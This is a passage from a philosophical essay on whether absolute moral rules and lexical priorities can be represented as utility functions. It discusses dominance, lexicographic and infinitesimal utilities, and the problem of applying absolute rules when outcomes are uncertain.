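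For some rules, though, the verdict seems correct. In Portmore's example, Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week, and finds that he can help either Mark alone or both Bill and Frank. Most of us would tell him to break his promise to Mark and keep the other two. But if breaking that promise would instead let another man, David, keep his own promises to Bill and Frank, we would tell Joe to help Mark. A function that counts all of Joe's broken promises and nobody else's gives both verdicts. Portmore argues that Setiya and Dougherty's ranking forbids Joe to break his promise to Mark in either case.

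Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, argues that an agent never has to choose between torturing one person today and being accountable for torturing several later. The paper compares moral agents to managers in a firm, each answerable for one account, though the money in all the accounts belongs to the firm. If the agent will still control her actions later, she has a better option, which is to torture nobody at any time. If a drug or a mad scientist will take away her control, the later torture won't go on her account.

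This reply can't help Joe, who can't keep all three promises. It looks stronger for the aid worker, who can tell the truth at every checkpoint. But an act's outcome is whatever would be the case if she performed it, and if she refuses to lie today, she will lie twice tomorrow. To get Schuessler's verdict, we have to rank whole plans, including plans she won't carry out, and then have her do today's part of the best one. Portmore takes this view of such cases. It is a reasonable view, but it means the function ranks plans instead of the outcomes of single acts.

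In a case from Frances Kamm, a man has set a bomb that will kill five people unless he now shoots someone else and puts the body over the bomb. A function that counts all of an agent's killings ranks shooting higher, since he will then have killed one person rather than five, but shooting seems clearly wrong. Portmore answers that the rule should count the times the agent treats someone as a mere means. The man did that to the five when he set the bomb and can't undo it now, so shooting would add a sixth. The verdict therefore depends on whether the penalty applies when the agent acts or when the victim dies, which "k × (killings)" doesn't specify.

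The alternative is to count only what the agent does now:

Uₜ = (people helped) − k × (lies she tells at time t)

Today's function gives no weight to tomorrow's lies, so she won't lie today to avoid them. This is why *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the consequentialising recipe as allowing value to be relative to times as well as agents. The drawback is that she needs a new function at every moment.

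Carl raised this objection on LessWrong, and lukeprog linked to it in an update to his post. Carl considered an absolute rule that assigns infinite disutility to any act he now believes is too likely to be a lie. Another commenter asked why the later utility function had to drop the weight on earlier lies, since keeping it makes no practical difference if Carl didn't lie then. Carl agreed about the past, setting aside exotic possibilities such as time travel. But he said the earlier function can't include the weight on later lies, because that would permit lying now to avoid lying later.

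The other commenter answered with a single function over whole histories, which gives negative infinity to any history in which "I lie" is true at any time. If the agent can always avoid lying, a history with no lies is always available, so the function never ranks a lie highest. This works only for an agent who has never lied and never will. If she lied once in childhood, every history open to her has a value of negative infinity, and the commenter accepted that all her later behaviour would be arbitrary. In the case with the pass, where she will lie either today or tomorrow, the function neither ranks today's lie higher nor rules it out.

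A function that changes from moment to moment can also lead the agent to undo her own arrangements. Suppose that on Monday the aid worker must book a road for Tuesday. The honest road reaches forty people, while the checkpoint road reaches sixty but requires her to lie on the way. On Tuesday she can still switch to the honest road, but she would lose medicine for five people. She counts only present lies, with k = 30.

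| What she does | People helped | Lies on Tuesday | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books the honest road | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Books the checkpoint road and takes it | 60 | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| Books the checkpoint road and switches | 35 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

On Monday she books the checkpoint road, because 60 is more than 40. On Tuesday the lie has become a present lie, and she pays to switch, because 35 is more than 30. She ends up helping thirty-five people honestly when she could have helped forty honestly, and she considers that worse on both days. (Some ways of discounting the future produce reversals of the same kind.)

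She can avoid the loss by predicting on Monday what she will do on Tuesday and booking the honest road. But Monday's function ranks another plan higher. Suppose she can give up medicine for ten people to make a booking on the road that requires a lie impossible to change. On Tuesday she must then either lie or turn back and help nobody, so she lies and helps fifty people, instead of the forty she would have helped by the honest road. She has given up medicine to make sure that she breaks her own rule. Most people who refuse to lie would also refuse to do this, and would consider arranging a lie dishonest in itself. Adding a penalty for arranging to lie solves this case, but the function must then distinguish lies she arranges from lies she merely foresees.

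Portmore's own theory falls between the two functions. He would allow someone to murder one person to prevent, say, dozens of murders she would otherwise commit herself, or hundreds by others. Applied to lying, this might mean a weight of 30 on a lie now, 10 on each of the aid worker's lies at other times, and 1 on each lie by anyone else. She then won't lie today to avoid two lies tomorrow (30 against 20), but she will to avoid four (30 against 40). But the weight on tomorrow's lie still rises overnight from 10 to 30. On Monday the checkpoint road is worth 50, which beats 40, and on Tuesday she pays to switch as before.

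### When a new option changes the answer

Dominance limits how moral verdicts can change when an option is added. Suppose that, with only two options, helping forty people honestly is right and helping sixty by lying is wrong. Adding a third option may make both wrong, but it can't make the lie right while the honest option is still available.

Brown's simplest counterexample is a theory that allows agents to do less than the best, as long as they do well enough. An act is right on this theory if it produces at least 0.8 times as much total well-being as every alternative.

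| | Well-being of the three options | Least that is good enough | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First situation | 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 | 80 |
| Second situation | 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 | 60 |

In the first situation, 100 is right and 80 is wrong, so dominance implies that 80 is wrong whenever 100 is available. But in the second situation, 80 is right even though 100 is available. No single ranking of these worlds can therefore put the right acts at the top in both situations.

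Someone who settles for "enough" can still have a utility function if the target is fixed. For the aid worker's target of fifty people, a function that rises to 50 and then stays flat works for every set of options. Brown's theory differs because its standard moves with the best available option. The theory has a good measure of outcomes, total well-being, which is the same in both situations, but it has no function that agents should always maximise.

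Ted Sider's self-other utilitarianism breaks dominance in another way. An act is right on this theory if it produces the greatest total well-being either for everyone or for everyone except the agent. Brown's example involves the agent and one other person.

| World | Agent's well-being | Other person's well-being |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w₁ | 1 | 1 |
| w₂ | 0 | 1 |
| w₃ | 1 | 0 |

When all three options are available, the agent may choose w₁, which has the greatest total, or w₂, in which the other person does as well as possible, but not w₃. When only w₂ and w₃ are available, the totals are equal and she may choose either. Adding w₁ to the options therefore makes w₃ wrong but leaves w₂ permissible.

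Sen's examples of menu-dependent choice, from the 1990s, concern ordinary preferences. A dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, because taking the last one would be rude, but she would take one if there were two. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing. In another example, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine.

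In the tea case, the offer of cocaine is evidence about the acquaintance, and expected utility theory already allows choices to change with evidence. The apple case involves no new information, since the guest knows everything about the apple either way. The natural fix is to include the menu in the outcome, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different outcomes. The guest ranks taking nothing above the first and below the second. One utility function then fits both choices and seems to describe what she cares about.

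Satisficing can be handled the same way, by including the menu in the outcome. "80 when 120 was available" becomes a different outcome from "80 when 100 was the maximum", and the first can rank lower. Brown objects, as he did to agent-relative rankings, that a ranking of world-and-menu pairs is never unique, because no choice compares pairs from different menus. A more basic problem is that if every difference in the menu makes a different outcome, no outcome appears on two menus, so no pattern of choices could violate dominance or form a cycle. The function would then fit whatever the agent did, just like the function that assigns 1 to every twitch.

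In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome uses the example of a man called Maurice to ask which differences between outcomes should count. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. His preferences appear to run in a circle. He can reply that there is no circle, because staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

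Broome answers that two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is worth avoiding, Maurice's distinction is legitimate and his preferences are transitive. If it isn't rational to care which trip he turned down, staying at home is a single outcome and his preferences are circular. By the same test, the guest may distinguish the last apple from one of two, because good manners give her a reason to, but she may not distinguish identical apples by whether they came from a wicker or a wire basket, unless something about baskets matters.

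I think this is the right kind of answer, but it weakens the claim that any coherent preferences can be written as a utility function.

We can no longer tell from the axioms alone whether Maurice is coherent. We must first judge which preferences are rational, which means judging what is worth caring about. Broome saw this as a problem for followers of Hume, who think that no preference is irrational in itself. They have no grounds for rejecting any distinction a person draws between outcomes, so they can never show that anyone's preferences are circular.

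The repair also makes some preferences hard to observe. Maurice can never choose between staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down the mountains, because each outcome includes the choice that led to it. A theorist who wants to assign utilities to both outcomes has to ask him which he would prefer and trust his answer.

### Dilemmas and permissions

The remaining condition is that there is always something the agent may do. Brown's example of a theory that breaks this condition absolutely bans violating rights but includes rights that sometimes conflict. If every available act violates somebody's right, every act is wrong. No ranking of the kind Brown requires can reproduce that verdict, because at least one act in a finite set always ranks at least as high as the rest.

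The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Peterson's suggestion that the ranking could be circular. If A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, then each act ranks below another, so all three are wrong. No utility function can represent this ranking, because it isn't transitive. A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's, which is impossible. A circular ranking also needs at least three acts. Someone who must violate either her brother's rights or her sister's has only two, and since neither can be both better and worse than the other, the suggestion can't make both wrong.

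Brown argues that gaps in the ranking don't create dilemmas either. They would if an act were right only when it was at least as good as every alternative. If neither of two violations is worse and they aren't equally bad, neither act passes that test. Brown rejects the test with an example. He imagines promising to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Great Britain and taking her to Salisbury Cathedral. She later learns that the cathedral and Stonehenge can't be ranked against each other. She has no complaint, because nothing in Britain is more impressive than what she saw. By the same reasoning, an act is one of the best if no alternative is better, and a consequentialist must allow it. Every finite set of acts contains at least one such act, so there is no dilemma.

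(Infinite sets are different. If the aid worker could write any whole number on a form and that many people would receive medicine, every number would be worse than some other. But conflicts between rights need only two options.)

Dreier accepts that consequentialists can't accommodate dilemmas but denies that this matters. His claim was that every *plausible* moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart, and he doesn't find theories with dilemmas plausible. Brown doesn't either, and he welcomes the result because it shows that consequentialism rules something out and so isn't empty. Both may be right about dilemmas, but this defence makes a claim about all moral theories depend on which ones we find plausible.

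Allowing gaps also brings back some of the theories that broke dominance. Take the satisficing theory, and let one world rank below another only if it has less than 0.8 times as much well-being. Then 120 outranks 80, but 100 doesn't. So 80 is outranked in the first situation but not in the second, and one incomplete ranking gives the correct verdicts in both. Brown points out that other rankings do too, since we can call two worlds with the same well-being either equal or unrankable without changing the verdicts. This is a good objection to calling the ranking "the good", but a weaker one to using it as a description. A ranking with gaps still can't be written as a utility function, because any two real numbers can be compared.

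Permissions have the same structure. Sider's theory in effect uses two rankings, as Schefflerian utilitarianism does. Suppose you have a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache. Taking the aspirin is better overall and giving it away is better for others, so you may do either. But under Sider's theory the man with two painkillers may not keep them, because giving them to the two strangers is better on both rankings. This is why Schefflerian utilitarianism multiplies the agent's own good by ten.

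On that version, suppose the man can also give one tablet to one stranger and throw the other away.

| Act | Good done to others | Total, with his own good × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep both tablets | 0 | 10 |
| Give both away | 2 | 2 |
| Give one away and waste the other | 1 | 1 |

If a man with two tablets can only keep both or give both away, he may do either, and the same is true if he can only keep both or give one away. But if he must choose between giving both and giving one, he has to give both. A single function that he should always maximise would have to assign equal value to two options whenever he may choose either. Keeping both would then have the same value as giving both and the same value as giving one, so giving both could not have a higher value than giving one, as the third choice requires.

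## Absolute priorities and the missing exchange rate

The aid worker with k = 30 gives one lie the same weight as reaching thirty people. One of her colleagues has no such exchange rate. He takes the road that requires fewer lies to officials, however many more people he could reach on the other. If both roads require the same number of lies, he takes the one that reaches more people.

In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls named this structure lexical priority, by comparison with a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* defines one moral requirement as having lexical priority over another if a single violation of the first is worse than any number of violations of the second.

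Absolute constraints have this structure. Kant appears to have thought it wrong to lie even to protect someone from harm. Elizabeth Anscombe held that nobody may knowingly punish a person for a crime he did not commit, and Nozick seems to have been as strict about coercion that violates a person's rights. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that the structure also appears in theories about which outcomes are good. John Stuart Mill, on the standard reading, thought intellectual pleasures better than any quantity of merely sensory ones. Derek Parfit suggested that a change that costs us one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, is for the worse even if it brings the people it affects a great net benefit. Cardinal Newman thought one venial sin worse than any amount of worldly suffering.

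The colleague doesn't seem confused, and his preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. If he has no utility function, the reason must lie elsewhere.

### A ranking that does not fit on the number line

Some lexical rankings have no real-valued utility function, not even an ordinal one. Rizza, in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (2015), credits the best-known example to the economist Gérard Debreu. It involves two values, each of which can take any real amount. Suppose a follower of Mill ranks lives by their hours of higher pleasure and uses hours of lower pleasure only to break ties. Let (h, l) be a life with h hours of higher pleasure and l of lower, and suppose that some function u gives better lives higher numbers. Dean sets out the proof for students in *Utility Maximization 2*. It shows in four steps that no such function exists.

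1. Fix any amount h of higher pleasure. The life (h, 2) is better than (h, 1), so u(h, 2) is larger than u(h, 1), and there is a gap between them on the number line.
2. Take a larger amount, h′. Even (h′, 1) is better than (h, 2), so the gap for h′ begins above the point where the gap for h ends. No two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap on the number line, however narrow, contains a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers). Pick one from each gap. Because the gaps don't overlap, different amounts of higher pleasure get different fractions.
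4. There must then be at least as many fractions as real numbers, but there aren't. We can put all the fractions in a list. No list contains all the real numbers, because we can always write a decimal that differs from the first entry in its first place, from the second entry in its second place, and so on.

The proof rules out every function, including those with jumps, and uses only two amounts of lower pleasure. No function works because the higher pleasure has more levels than any list could hold, and each level needs its own gap between utility values. So completeness and transitivity don't guarantee a utility function. Eugene Fama and Merton Miller wrote that they do, and *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* points out this error to researchers in finance.

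If we can list the outcomes, a utility function always exists. We go down the list and give each outcome a number. If the agent is indifferent between the new outcome and an earlier one, we reuse the earlier number. Otherwise we choose a number above, below or between the earlier ones, wherever the outcome belongs in her ranking. There is always room, since between any two real numbers there is another. Any two outcomes have their numbers after finitely many steps, and later steps never change them, so the numbers rank every pair of outcomes as she does.

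The colleague counts whole people and whole lies, so we can list his outcomes. If he reaches n people, one function that works is

V = n / (n + 1) − (lies told)

A day without lies on which he reaches nobody gets 0. A day with one lie that lets him reach a million people gets about −0.000001, and a day with two lies always gets less than −1. So the colleague has an ordinary real-valued utility function for choices between sure outcomes. The follower of Mill could have one too, if he measured higher pleasure in whole seconds.

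### A finite weight under risk

To see what happens when he isn't sure whether he will lie, it helps to use a simpler function. Let g be the good an act does, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let

U = g − M if the act is a lie, and U = g if it is not

where M is at least 1. No lie can score above 1 − M, which is zero or less, and no honest act can score below zero. Someone who maximises U therefore won't lie when an honest act is available, however much good the lie would do, and this matches the absolute rule. (If M is exactly 1, the best possible lie ties with an honest act that does no good. Any larger M breaks the tie.)

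Now suppose that a safe road does 0.1 units of good with no lie. Another road does 0.9 units, but there is a chance p that he will have to lie on the way. The expected utility of the second road is 0.9 − pM. This is more than 0.1 whenever

p < 0.8 / M

The table gives the chances of lying that someone would accept with two different weights.

| Gain in good | Acceptable chance of a lie, M = 1 | Acceptable chance of a lie, M = 1,000 |
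| --- | --- | --- |
| From 0.1 to 0.9 | Below 80% | Below 0.08% (1 in 1,250) |
| From 0.50 to 0.51 | Below 1% | Below 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

Apart from the one tie, people with these two weights agree about every choice between sure outcomes, but one will accept a thousand times as much risk of lying as the other. With M = 1, a person who would never tell a certain lie will take a road on which he has a 79% chance of telling one. Raising M to 1,000 brings him closer to an absolutist, but he still accepts some risk. For a gain of size d, he accepts any chance of lying below d/M, which is greater than zero for every finite M. So M is an exchange rate, although choices between sure outcomes never reveal it.

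The colleague prefers the honest act that does 0.9 units of good (A) to the honest act that does 0.1 units (B), and prefers B to the lie (C). The continuity axiom then requires some gamble between A and C that he finds exactly as good as B. If he maximises U, it is the gamble with a 0.8/M chance of the lie. But if he refuses every risk of lying for the sake of doing more good, he prefers the gamble to B when the chance of C is zero, and prefers B when the chance is any higher. No gamble is exactly as good as B for him, which violates continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the same argument for any outcome that an agent treats as infinitely bad. They have AI systems in mind, where the outcome might be a critical safety failure.

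Debreu's problem also returns, and it needs only these three outcomes. For every chance of lying short of certainty, there are two prospects, one that otherwise leads to A and one that otherwise leads to B. The colleague prefers the first, but he prefers either of them to any prospect with a higher chance of lying. Each chance of lying therefore needs its own gap on the number line, and there are too many chances. So no real-valued function represents his ranking of prospects, even as a bare order. (If probabilities had to be fractions, an ordinal function would exist, but it could not work by expected utility.)

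An absolutist might settle for the function U and accept its small risks. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that orthodox expected utility theory gives absolutists an answer to critics who say they can't handle risk. But U matches the absolute rule only because g never exceeds 1. If g were simply the number of people helped, enough people would outweigh any finite M, and the rule would have a threshold. The value of the lesser good therefore needs an upper limit. Smith gives an example in which one person's headache has a utility of −1, two people's headaches −1½, three people's −1¾ and so on, while a death has a utility of −2. No number of headaches is then as bad as the death. He objects that this places a different value on different people's wellbeing, since the third sufferer counts for half as much as the second. In *Absolutism and its Limits*,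 Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn at first find such limits more promising than giving lives infinite weight, but go on to argue against them.

### Lists and infinitesimals

Setting M to ordinary infinity is too crude a way to represent someone who accepts no risk. Smith imagines a patient with a fatal disease and three drugs that would cure it. The first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance, and the third a chance of one in a hundred million. If death has a utility of −∞, all three drugs have an expected utility of −∞, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite, so under the theory they are equally good.

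A list of numbers solves this problem. We give death the utility (−1, 0), where the first entry records deaths and the second records lesser harms. We average each entry separately, so the drugs get (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0). We compare first entries, and look at second entries only if the first are equal. The third drug ranks highest because its first entry is the largest. For the colleague, the first entry is minus the number of lies and the second is the good he does. The safe road gets (0, 0.1) and the risky one (−p, 0.9), so he takes the safe road whenever p is above zero.

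Von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered utilities of this kind, as *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) recounts, and Melvin Hausner developed the theory in 1954. His theorem keeps three of the four axioms and drops continuity. For finitely many outcomes, an agent's preferences over prospects satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there are functions u₁, u₂, …, u_K such that

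she prefers L to L′ exactly when EUᵢ(L) > EUᵢ(L′) at the first i where the two expected utilities differ

If continuity also holds, one utility function is enough, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Even without continuity, a person with preferences over n outcomes never needs more than n − 1 functions.

*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) sketches a proof that shows where the list comes from. The proof treats each prospect as a set of probabilities and considers every change in those probabilities that the agent would welcome. Independence ensures that the sum of two welcome changes is also welcome. We can therefore draw a flat surface through the point of no change so that every welcome change lies on the same side of it or in it. The direction of that surface gives the first utility function. Welcome changes that lie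 in the surface are ties under the first function, so we repeat the procedure inside the surface, which has one dimension fewer. The dimensions run out after at most n − 1 steps.

The prospects over the colleague's three outcomes form a triangle with corners A, B and C. His first function is constant along lines parallel to the side from A to B, because every prospect on such a line has the same chance of a lie. His second function ranks the prospects along each line. For someone with a finite M, the lines of constant utility run at a different angle, and she is indifferent between all the prospects on any one of them, so her preferences need no second function.

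The theorem also says how much of the list is arbitrary. An ordinary cardinal function leaves us free to choose the scale and the zero point. With a list, we can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. So these three lists represent exactly the same preferences:

- (−lies, people)
- (−lies, people − 30 × lies)
- (−lies, people + 500 × lies)

We can add a term for lies to the second entry in the colleague's list, using the aid worker's rate of thirty people per lie or a rate that treats lies as a benefit, and he will make all the same choices. The second entry matters only when two options have the same expected number of lies, and then the added term is the same for both.

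Lexical preferences needn't be moral. Blume and colleagues describe John Chipman's model of an investor who first minimises the chance of bankruptcy and then maximises expected wealth among portfolios with the same chance of it. Each result has a list of two numbers, where the first is 0 for bankruptcy and 1 for anything else, and the second is her wealth.

Another approach keeps one number per outcome but uses a larger number system. An infinitesimal is a number greater than zero but smaller than ½, ⅓, ¼ and every other fraction of that form. To get one, add to the real numbers a number c that is larger than all of them, keep the usual laws of arithmetic, and take ε = 1/c. Rizza proves that r + εs represents Debreu's ranking, where r is the amount of the first value and s the amount of the second. For the colleague, this gives

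U = ε × (people helped) − (lies told)

Any finite number of people multiplied by ε is less than 1, so no finite number of people can make up for a lie. Any other positive infinitesimal would work as well as ε.

The formula for acceptable risk also applies here. Dividing this function by ε measures good in people and shows that a lie is as bad as reaching 1/ε fewer people, so M is 1/ε. A road that reaches d more people is then worth taking if the chance of lying is below d × ε. No ordinary probability above zero is that small. But if we also allow infinitesimal probabilities, there is a chance of lying at which he is exactly indifferent, so a version of continuity holds again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise contrasts enlarged number systems, which allow versions of the axiom, with lists of utilities, which violate it.

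### Whether a list is a utility function with a tradeoff

There is a good case for calling the list a utility function. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, uses the term for lists of real numbers in dictionary order. Peterson also counts such lists as utility functions, though not of von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, defends absolutists by keeping expected value theory and letting them violate continuity. The colleague still maximises something. He averages over possible outcomes, as the aid worker does, and we can use his list to predict what he will do at the next checkpoint.

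Blume and colleagues take the opposite view of the terminology, writing that without continuity "a numerical representation of preferences is no longer possible". They connect the axiom with an old theme in economics, that a person will always give up some of one good for enough of another. But the colleague will never accept more people in exchange for telling a lie, or for any increase in his chance of telling one.

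Either use of "utility function" is reasonable, but the wider one makes the claim that coherent people have utility functions much less informative. Blume and colleagues report a theorem of Chipman's that every complete and transitive ranking of any set can be represented by lists, if the lists can be long enough, which for some rankings means longer than an ordinary infinite sequence. Saying that someone has a utility function in this sense adds nothing to saying that her ranking is complete and transitive. Hausner's theorem is more informative because it includes independence and specifies how she averages over risks.

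The word "tradeoff" is harder to apply to the colleague's preferences, because his list contains no exchange rate. The infinitesimal version has one, 1/ε people per lie, but this rate is infinite, so no possible number of people equals it, and other infinite rates fit his choices just as well. So the third of the five claims, that one finite exchange rate governs risky choices, is false of him.

Someone who still wants to give him an exchange rate has to argue that violating continuity is a mistake. The best evidence for that is how rarely the number of people he could help affects his choices. He considers it only when two roads carry exactly the same chance of a lie, which seldom happens.

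## Absolute rules when the outcome is uncertain

The aid worker's colleague, who puts honesty ahead of helping any number of people, has to take the road with the lower chance of a lie, even if the difference is one in a billion. Critics argue that every other way of applying an absolute rule to uncertain cases also fails, and that the only solution is to set an exchange rate between keeping the rule and other goals.

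The standard example comes from Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. (This is Michael Smith, not Martin Smith, who used the examples of the headaches and the three drugs and has since built a model in reply.) A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be doing this on purpose, or he may not know he is doing it. Under the moral theory behind the example, which Tarsney spells out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, one ought to kill a culpable attacker to defend others, but one must never kill an innocent person, even one who is a threat. The problem is to say how likely it must be that the skier is guilty before one may shoot.

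### Huemer's three options

Huemer argues that the problem arises for any view that gives one consideration lexical priority over another. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If an act is certain to break an absolute rule, no amount of a lesser good can justify it.
2. If an act has only some chance of breaking the rule, either enough of the lesser good would justify it or no amount would. Raising the chance never makes the act easier to justify.
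3. So the lesser good stops counting at some point: as soon as there is any chance of a violation, or only when a violation is certain, or at a threshold in between.
4. All three answers have unacceptable results, so we should give up absolute rules.

If the rule forbids any chance of a violation, nobody may shoot the skier, because nobody is ever completely certain that a stranger is guilty. An absolute rule about promises would be even more restrictive. It would make every option wrong, because anything you do today might break a promise you made years ago and have forgotten. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) quotes Shelly Kagan's picture of people huddled in a corner, afraid to move in case they kill someone.

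If the rule forbids only acts that are certain to violate it, it almost never applies. It would permit shooting a skier who was 99.9% likely to be innocent if enough lives depended on it. An absolutist could require far larger benefits than a consequentialist would, but some benefit would still be large enough to justify shooting.

A threshold looks like the sensible compromise, and most of the debate is about whether it works.

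### When two permissible acts add up to a forbidden one

Suppose one may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is at most 10%. Jackson and Smith imagine two skiers on different slopes, each about to kill a different group of ten. Each has a 9% chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent. One may shoot the first skier, and one may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

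1 − 0.91 × 0.91 = 17.19%

so one may not shoot both. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem, because permissions for single acts don't agglomerate, or add up, to a permission for the pair.

Huemer calls the principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" wording excludes cases like a bomb that either of two cuts will defuse but that explodes if both are made. The skiers' case is different because shooting one skier does not affect the result of shooting the other.

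Thresholds cause the reverse problem for people who put one kind of good above all others. On Parfit's view that the best things in life outweigh any amount of lesser goods, a certain masterpiece is worth more than any amount of help for people whose lives are barely worth living. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 and two struggling artists who need $10,000 each. Suppose the threshold is again 10%, and each artist has a 9% chance of producing a masterpiece if the donor pays. Each gift falls below the threshold, so the money would do more good if it went to the poor. But the two gifts together have a 17% chance of producing a masterpiece, so the donor should make both. This violates a matching principle, "Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right", because each gift is a mistake whether or not the donor makes the other, yet making both is the best choice.

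Small risks add up quickly under Anscombe's absolute rule against knowingly punishing the innocent. If courts had to be certain of guilt, they could never punish anyone. If they instead convict when the chance of innocence is 0.01%, a thousandth of the 10% threshold, the chance that they have punished at least one innocent person passes 10% after 1,054 convictions. After a million convictions, they will have punished about a hundred innocent people. Anyone who sets up such a system knows this will happen, so the rule seems to forbid having courts at all.

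Absolutists can reply that the acts are not morally independent. Perhaps one may shoot either skier, but shooting the first uses up most of the risk one may take. This reply is reasonable for two skiers but much less so for juries. If everyone's risks count towards the same total, the standard of proof has to rise with every trial in the country. If only the juror's own risks count, a juror who has already helped to convict someone with a 4% chance of innocence might have to be 99% sure of guilt in a second trial, while another juror in that trial needs to be only 95% sure.

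### Intentions, and what each person can object to

The doctrine of double effect could let an absolute rule forbid every chance of a violation without forbidding nearly everything. It distinguishes harm an agent intends from harm the agent only foresees. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory may not know whether civilians will die, but he knows he isn't trying to kill any. If the absolute rule covers only intended harm to innocent people, he can be sure of keeping it.

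Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain of their own intentions, since some might be unconscious. Huemer suggests limiting the rule to conscious intentions, then raises a more serious difficulty. Someone who shoots the skier certainly intends to harm him but doesn't know whether he is innocent. So we still have to say how likely his innocence must be before the rule forbids shooting him.

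A defender might restrict the rule to acts that aim to harm *someone innocent*. Huemer points out that this could excuse a pilot who bombs a city to terrify the enemy into surrender, since he doesn't care whether the people below are innocent and his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. The doctrine exists largely to condemn this pilot. Condemning him requires considering what he has good reason to believe about his victims, which again raises a question about probability.

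This reply works better for a rule against lying than for a rule against killing the innocent. Whether someone is lying depends mainly on what she believes and intends, not on facts about a stranger. And if the colleague takes a road where officials may question him, he can still refuse to lie to them. He risks being turned back, but he doesn't risk lying unless he expects his resolve to fail. So the most extreme absolutists about lying may have less trouble with risk than the debate suggests, though they must still decide what to do about remarks that might count as lies.

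Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the threshold by asking to whom the constraint is owed. If the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to, the two skiers are separate cases. Each can object only to the 9% chance that he is innocent, and nobody faces a 17% chance of being wronged. Courts are acceptable for the same reason, since each innocent person runs only a small risk of conviction.

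Suppose no one may face more than a 10% risk of an unjust death. This rule would allow each of two independent 9% risks to the same person but forbid the two together, though such cases are rarer. Huemer's stronger objection is about a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it would take.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Innocent deaths on average |
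| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building that holds either 500 soldiers or, with a 10% chance, 500 civilians | 10% | 50 |
| Let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The individual rule forbids shooting the brother but allows destroying a city. An individualist could try to avoid this by letting people object to what actually happens to them, as well as to the risk they faced beforehand. A million people could then object to the missile. But the hundred innocent people whom the courts punish could also object to their punishment, so the rule would again forbid courts.

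### A threshold with a reason behind it

Even if a threshold could avoid these problems, we would still need a reason to set it at, say, 10% rather than 11%. Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle that requires much less than maximising expected utility. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, compare a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails with one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The first ticket is worse if the coin lands heads, but it is just as likely to pay at least $1 and more likely to pay at least $2. It is hard to see what reason anyone could have to choose the second.

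Tarsney imagines having tickets to a big game and vaguely remembering a promise to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house that afternoon. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. He follows a model by Colyvan, Cox and Steele, which assigns +∞ to keeping a promise and −∞ to breaking one. Let p be the chance that he promised.

| | He promised (p) | He did not promise (1 − p) |
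| --- | --- | --- |
| Paint | +∞ | 5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | 20 |

Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, and only painting can be worth +∞. That leaves the level of 20, which painting reaches with probability p and the game reaches with probability 1 − p, so painting dominates exactly when p is at least 50%. If there is also a one in three chance that his team will lose and make the afternoon miserable, the game reaches 20 with probability ⅔(1 − p), and the threshold falls to 40%.

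This improves on picking a number, and it avoids multiplying infinities by probabilities. But the threshold is the same for white lies as for killing, and it is far too lax for killing. A judge shouldn't feel free to sentence a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that dominance sets only a minimum and that absolutists can add stricter principles. They would then have to justify the stricter threshold another way.

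The derivation also depends on treating the *keeping* of a promise as infinitely good. If breaking a promise were infinitely bad but keeping one had only its ordinary value, painting could never be worth 20, and the game would have some chance of being worth 20 at any p below 100%. Painting would then dominate only if the promise were certain. (Tarsney argues elsewhere that enough background uncertainty about the value of one's options removes the need for this assumption.)

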